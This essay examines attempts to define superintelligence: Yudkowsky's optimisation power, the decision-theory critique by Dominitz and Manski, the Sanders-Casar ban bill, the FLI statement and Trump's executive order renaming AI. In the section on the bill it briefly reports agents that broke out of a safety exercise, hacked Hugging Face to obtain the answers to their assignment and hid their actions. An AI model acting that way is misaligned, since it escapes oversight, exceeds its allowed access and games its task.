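In 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring this ability in bits and called it optimisation power. We rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one achieved)

If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each further bit halves that fraction.

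Suppose a driver leaves a depot with parcels for seven customers and wants to finish as early as possible. The driver can visit them in 5,040 different orders. If the driver chooses the fifth-fastest route, five of the 5,040 routes are at least as fast as the chosen one. That is about one in 1,000, or 10 bits. The fastest route would give 12.3 bits, the maximum possible for this problem.

The same formula applies to a chess program, a company or a bird building a nest. But Yudkowsky didn't think a high score in one domain was enough for intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but only people can build both. He therefore described intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains.

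We need to know what the system prefers before we can calculate the score. If the driver's employer cares about fuel, and the route ranks 2,520th out of 5,040 for fuel, its score falls from 10 bits to 1. We can't work out the preferences from the result alone, because every outcome is the best one under some set of preferences. For example, a rock that rolls down a hill gets a perfect score if we assume a preference for the exact spot where it stops.

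We also need a way of counting outcomes. Suppose the routes take between 120 and 375 minutes, and the driver takes 123. If we count finishing times in whole minutes instead of routes, there are 256 possible outcomes and four are at least as good as the driver's, so the driver gets 6 bits instead of 10. If we also count every way of losing the parcels or driving to the wrong city, even a slow route gets a very high score. This choice matters as much as the choice of reference machine does for the Legg-Hutter score, and seems just as arbitrary.

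A single outcome may also be luck. Someone who wins a lottery by matching six numbers out of 49 has beaten odds of one in 14 million and scores nearly 24 bits. We can deal with this by testing a system many times. A harder problem is that the measure uses only the order of the outcomes. The fastest route gets 12.3 bits whether it saves an hour or a second, so a system can get a high score without making much difference.

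Yudkowsky divided optimisation power by the resources used, so that brute force wouldn't count as intelligence. Trying random solutions and keeping the best typically yields about 10 bits after a thousand tries and 20 bits after a million, which is only 0.00002 bits per try for the million. A system that reached 20 bits in 50 tries would get 0.4 bits per try, which seems to reflect fairly how much better it is.

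However, a single blind guess gets about 1.4 bits on average, so it has a higher ratio than either of them. Goertzel's variant of the Legg-Hutter measure, which also divides by effort, has the same fault. We'd also have to choose which resource to divide by, because a brain might score higher per unit of energy and a computer per unit of time.

In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence, without using bits, as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about chosen outcomes. They make an exception for problems where there is little room to improve on humans, which covers coin tosses and perhaps forecasting. But "much more capable" is no more exact than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

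### When several decisions are reasonable

Measuring a system by its results assumes that we can tell good decisions from bad ones. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (first appeared September 2025) that this is often impossible when data are missing. Larger samples don't help, because the same kinds of people are missing from them too.

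Suppose 100 patients try a new drug. Sixty of them report back, and 45 of those have recovered. Nobody knows what happened to the other 40. If none of them recovered, the drug cures 45% of patients, and if all of them did, it cures 85%. In general, for an outcome between 0 and 1,

lowest possible average = (average among those who reported) × (share who reported)

highest possible average = lowest possible average + (share missing)

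Here the lowest is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the highest is 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85. If we tested 10,000 patients and 40% again disappeared, the range would still be 40 percentage points wide.

Now suppose the old drug cures 60%, and a health service has to decide what share of future patients should get the new one. Dominitz and Manski describe three well-known rules for such cases:

- **Bayes.** Assign probabilities to the possibilities and choose the action with the best average result. If every cure rate from 45% to 85% is equally likely, the average is 65%, so everyone should get the new drug.
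- **Maximin.** Choose the action with the best worst case. The new drug might cure only 45%, so everyone should get the old one.
- **Minimax regret.** Regret is the gap between the result of an action and the best result that was possible. This rule chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic.

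Minimax regret divides the patients between the two drugs. If a share d of them get the new drug, the regret is 15d points if it cures 45% and 25(1 − d) points if it cures 85%. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at d = 62.5%.

| Share given the new drug | Average cure rate | Worst cure rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | **60%** | 25 points |
| 62.5% | 63.1% | 50.6% | **9.4 points** |
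| 100% | **65%** | 45% | 15 points |

Each of the three choices is the best by one rule. If a machine chose 100% and a committee of doctors chose 62.5%, we couldn't conclude that either was more intelligent. Waiting for the results wouldn't settle it, because the machine would have done better if the new drug cured 80% but worse if it cured 50%. Even the Bayes rule can favour the old drug, since someone who thinks that only one in five of the missing patients recovered will estimate a cure rate of 53%.

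The Legg-Hutter score avoids this problem only by building in the Bayes rule, with probabilities that come from program length.

Dominitz and Manski's objection applies only to choices between actions that no other action dominates. If a machine traced enough of the missing patients to narrow the range to 70–75%, the new drug would beat the old one in every case, and all three rules would recommend it. A superintelligence might be better than us mainly because it had fewer such gaps in its knowledge. We then wouldn't have to choose between the rules to say that it made better decisions.

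This is close to Dominitz and Manski's own view of intelligence. For them, it is something like the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities. They don't think it consists in calculating quickly, since an abacus isn't more intelligent than its user. One way to get this set of possibilities wrong is to assume too much, for example that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others, when some may have stopped reporting because they felt well and others because they had died. Another is to ignore credible information and treat almost anything as possible.

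They accept that this doesn't give an exact definition, because it only moves the vagueness from "intelligent" to "realistic". They also saw no sign, as of May 2026, that the dominant approach to machine learning would produce systems better than humans at handling missing data. That may be right about current methods, but it isn't a reason to think no machine could do it.

### A ban on superintelligence

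Legislators who want to ban superintelligence can't wait for theorists to agree on what it is. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying it. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system only has to meet one of them:

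1. The system's abilities "match or exceed" those of humans over a "broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it so that they did.
2. The system is capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government or "undermining" it.

The first definition sets a much lower threshold than Bostrom's, which requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains. A machine that equalled an ordinary person at most things would be an AGI to most writers, but a superintelligence under this definition.

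The sponsors issued this summary on 3 September, before they introduced the bill. The bill seems to be somewhat stricter. It covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes the banned systems as exceeding human cognition rather than matching it. The difference could matter a great deal, because a system that beat humans at 30 tasks out of 100 and lost at the rest might well cover "a broad range" but not "most".

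Neither version, as described, specifies which humans to compare the system with, and whether the ban would cover existing systems depends mainly on this. The leading models of late 2026 outperform a typical adult in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and forecasting, which is arguably a broad range and may even be most cognitive tasks, depending on how we count them. The same models still fall short of professionals on most freelance projects. If the comparison is with the best humans in each field, the models would probably fall outside the first definition.

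The phrase about easy modification widens the summary's definition further, because a developer would have to consider what its model could do with any software someone might reasonably connect to it. Changing the harness, for example, is an easy modification, and a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

The bill's structure suggests that its sponsors don't think superintelligence exists yet. Besides permanently banning superintelligence, the bill would pause work on "advanced AI", which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. There would be much less point in pausing work on the best current models if the bill already banned them as superintelligences. Roll Call reports that Casar also said the bill wouldn't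 pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. But a court might give more weight to the definition's wording than to what the sponsors expected it to cover.

The second definition is a definition by effect. A system qualifies if it could cause one specified outcome, so there is no need to rank every possible outcome. The definition also covers jagged systems, which are strong at some tasks and weak at others, and this is an advantage in a law meant to prevent disaster. A program that could design a pandemic but couldn't plan a holiday would be dangerous enough to count, although few people would call it superintelligent.

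It is hard to find out whether a system meets this definition. Nobody can run the test, and the result would depend on the system's circumstances as well as its abilities. A model might be able to disempower humanity if it had a billion dollars, control of many computers and no opposition, but not if it had only a chat window. Sanders's announcement referred to an attack on the company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents had broken out of a safety exercise and hacked the company to get the answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. This is evidence that current systems can plan and coordinate against people's wishes, but it falls far short of showing that they could overpower humanity.

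"Undermining the U.S. government" is a much lower threshold. A system that could run a convincing disinformation campaign or break into a government database might be able to undermine the government without threatening humanity. A court could read the phrase narrowly, because the summary treats undermining the government as a way of disempowering humanity, but the word "undermining" by itself is broad.

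The penalties make this vagueness more serious. People who violate the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors can identify a nuclear weapon from its materials and design, but nobody can yet identify a superintelligence by examining its code. The bill's only exact threshold, 10²⁵ operations, applies to the temporary pause rather than the permanent ban.

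Regulators might more easily apply what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Evaluators can test for each of these now. But the list would need careful drafting, because the deception criterion could also cover a poker program that bluffs.

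Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the bill in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which gives the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Neither of the summary's definitions mentions control. The first would ban a system that broadly matched humans even if it always obeyed.

### Higher and lower thresholds

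The best-known public call for a ban uses a much higher threshold. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry. Its preamble described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) and strong public support.

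An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, used wording closer to the Sanders-Casar summary. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would create a programme to assess systems that could match or exceed human cognition across most domains, among other things. A low threshold does less harm in that bill because a developer whose system met it would face an evaluation rather than prison.

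| Text | Compared with | Range | Margin | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Nothing, in law |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | A ban until the conditions are met |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Human cognition | Most domains | Matching is enough | Evaluation |
| Sanders-Casar summary, 2026 | Human performance | A broad range | Matching is enough | A permanent ban |
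| Sanders-Casar bill, as Stan describes it | Human performance | Most domains or tasks | Any lead | A permanent ban |

The institute's wording fits the ordinary meaning of superintelligence better, but it would be hard to enforce because a developer might not know a system would significantly outperform all humans until after training it. That would be too late if superintelligence is as dangerous as the signatories fear.

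A margin of safety may be a good reason for the lower threshold in the Sanders-Casar summary. Countries set the legal limit for blood alcohol well below the level at which nobody could drive, because they want drivers to stop before then. A ban on superintelligence could likewise begin at the human level. This might be sensible policy, but it would still be misleading to call everything above that threshold superintelligent.

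### "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump gave the term a far broader meaning. Executive Order 14434, which he signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had argued at the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

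The order doesn't change which systems any law covers. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order defines SI the way federal law already defines AI, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

This definition has no threshold. Under it, a spam filter is a super intelligence because it predicts which messages you don't want, and so is a program that recommends films. The order changes the name but keeps the underlying definition, which still separates AI from other technology. As an attempt to define superintelligence, it would fail because it includes systems that are clearly not superintelligent.

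The change could still cause confusion, because the name was already in use as what Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls a term of art. An agency could now publish a plan to promote SI while Congress considers a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and the two documents would be about very different things. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, because state laws, contracts and company policies will go on using "AI".

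The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the existing definition of AI. It is unclear whether Kratsios has submitted a proposal, which would change the law only if Congress passed it.

A new definition could repeat the current one under another name, or it could add a threshold. For a threshold, the drafters would have to say which humans a system must surpass, at which tasks and by how much. They might also reconsider the phrase about human-defined objectives. Some writers expect a superintelligence to set its own goals, and a system that pursued only those goals might not count as "Super Intelligence" under the current wording.
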